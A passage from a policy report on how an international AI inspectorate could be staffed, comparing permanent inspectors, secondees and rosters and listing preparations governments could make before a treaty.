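International inspectorates usually take much longer to build. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model agreement on comprehensive inspections came thirteen years later, and it set up a dedicated training section for inspectors only in 1980. The chemical weapons inspectorate is the better precedent because its member states paid to train the first class of inspectors before the treaty took effect.

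Governments and researchers could do several things now without a treaty:

| Preparation | Who could do it | What it would save |
|---|---|---|
| Draft inspection standards and a syllabus | National AI institutes | Months of argument before the first course |
| Database of public information on models, chips and data centres | Researchers | A starting point for records examiners |
| Trial inspections between two countries | Governments | Mistakes in the first real ones |
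| List of screened applicants | National institutes, with agreed national shares | Most of the six months of recruitment |
| Agreements to lend supervisors | Evaluation bodies and governments | Up to two years, if they raise the number from 20 to 63 |
| First cohort of trainees | A few willing governments | 18 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office has also offered other countries the institute's expertise in model safety. The offer is not about training inspectors, but the institute could accept foreign trainees under it.

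A database of public information on AI is probably the cheapest useful step. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, official documents and social media posts on nuclear technology. Each analyst covers several countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries. Krawec rates an AI equivalent as highly feasible because it doesn't need the consent of any company or government. It would be incomplete, but future records examiners could practise on it, for example by comparing a company's announcements with planning documents and chip shipments.

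*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment to try out ways of measuring underground nuclear tests. The treaty it concerned dated from 1974, so the two sides had gone fourteen years without an agreed method. A similar experiment for AI could involve just one American and one Chinese data centre, with each side's inspectors trying to confirm the other's list of chips. If the inspectors failed, the exercise would still show which skills the syllabus lacked.

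Training a cohort before a treaty is the most expensive item and the one most likely to be wasted. A cohort of 60 would still be useful without a treaty, because national institutes and audit firms are short of people with the same skills. A government could reasonably treat the program as training for its own institute and keep the option of lending the graduates to an agency later.

### Permanent staff, secondments or a roster

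An agency can employ its inspectors, borrow them or call them up when it needs them. The numbers favour permanent staff for routine work.

Secondment is the fastest way to get people who already know the subject. An experienced evaluator on a two-year loan could train for a month and work for the other 23, so the agency could keep 160 inspectors in the field by borrowing about 83 people a year. Secondment works badly for beginners. If they trained for a year and went home after two, the agency would need to train about 188 people every year and keep 63 supervisors permanently, instead of needing them once.

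Borrowed inspectors also have two employers, as UNSCOM's did in Iraq. An AI agency would borrow some of its staff from companies, and an engineer on loan from one developer could not credibly inspect that developer or its competitors. Staff on loan from companies could safely teach, build tools and advise on methods. Inspectors should come from governments or nonprofits, under contracts that forbid them to take instructions from their usual employer.

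A roster costs little between inspections but is poor value for routine work. If each member can give 20 days a year, the agency would need 1,040 people to cover its 20,800 days. Retraining each of them for five days a year would take 5,200 days, compared with 800 for a permanent staff of 160. Many members would also work for AI companies or hope to, because most of the expertise is there.

Rosters make more sense than permanent staff for work that comes in bursts. Forty challenge inspections a year, each with eight people for ten days, take 3,200 person-days. The agency would need 25 more permanent staff to cover them, who would have little to do in a quiet year. A roster of 160 could do the same work and grow or shrink as needed. Stein and colleagues recommend that national bodies keep a similar pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance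 so that they can start quickly. For a challenge inspection, the agency would also need the inspected country to approve each name on the roster.

| | Permanent staff | Secondees | Roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until first useful work | 18 months | 1–3 months, if already expert | A few days, once trained |
| Days of inspection a year | About 130 | About 130 | About 20 |
| Best use | Routine reviews and visits; team leaders | Supervising the first cohorts; rare skills | Challenge inspections; specialist questions |
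| Main weakness | Slow to build | Divided loyalty; leave after a few years | Conflicts of interest; skills go out of date |

These models suit different stages of the agency's development. The agency could open with 20 to 25 secondees, who would write the procedures, train the first cohort and carry out a few trial inspections. Permanent inspectors would take over the routine work from month 18, and the secondees could leave gradually once enough graduates had a year's experience and could supervise. People who later left the permanent staff, including those who reached a limit on their service, could join the roster. If 22 left each year and half of them agreed to join, the roster would gain about 11 former inspectors a year, so the agency would have to recruit most of its first roster members from outside.
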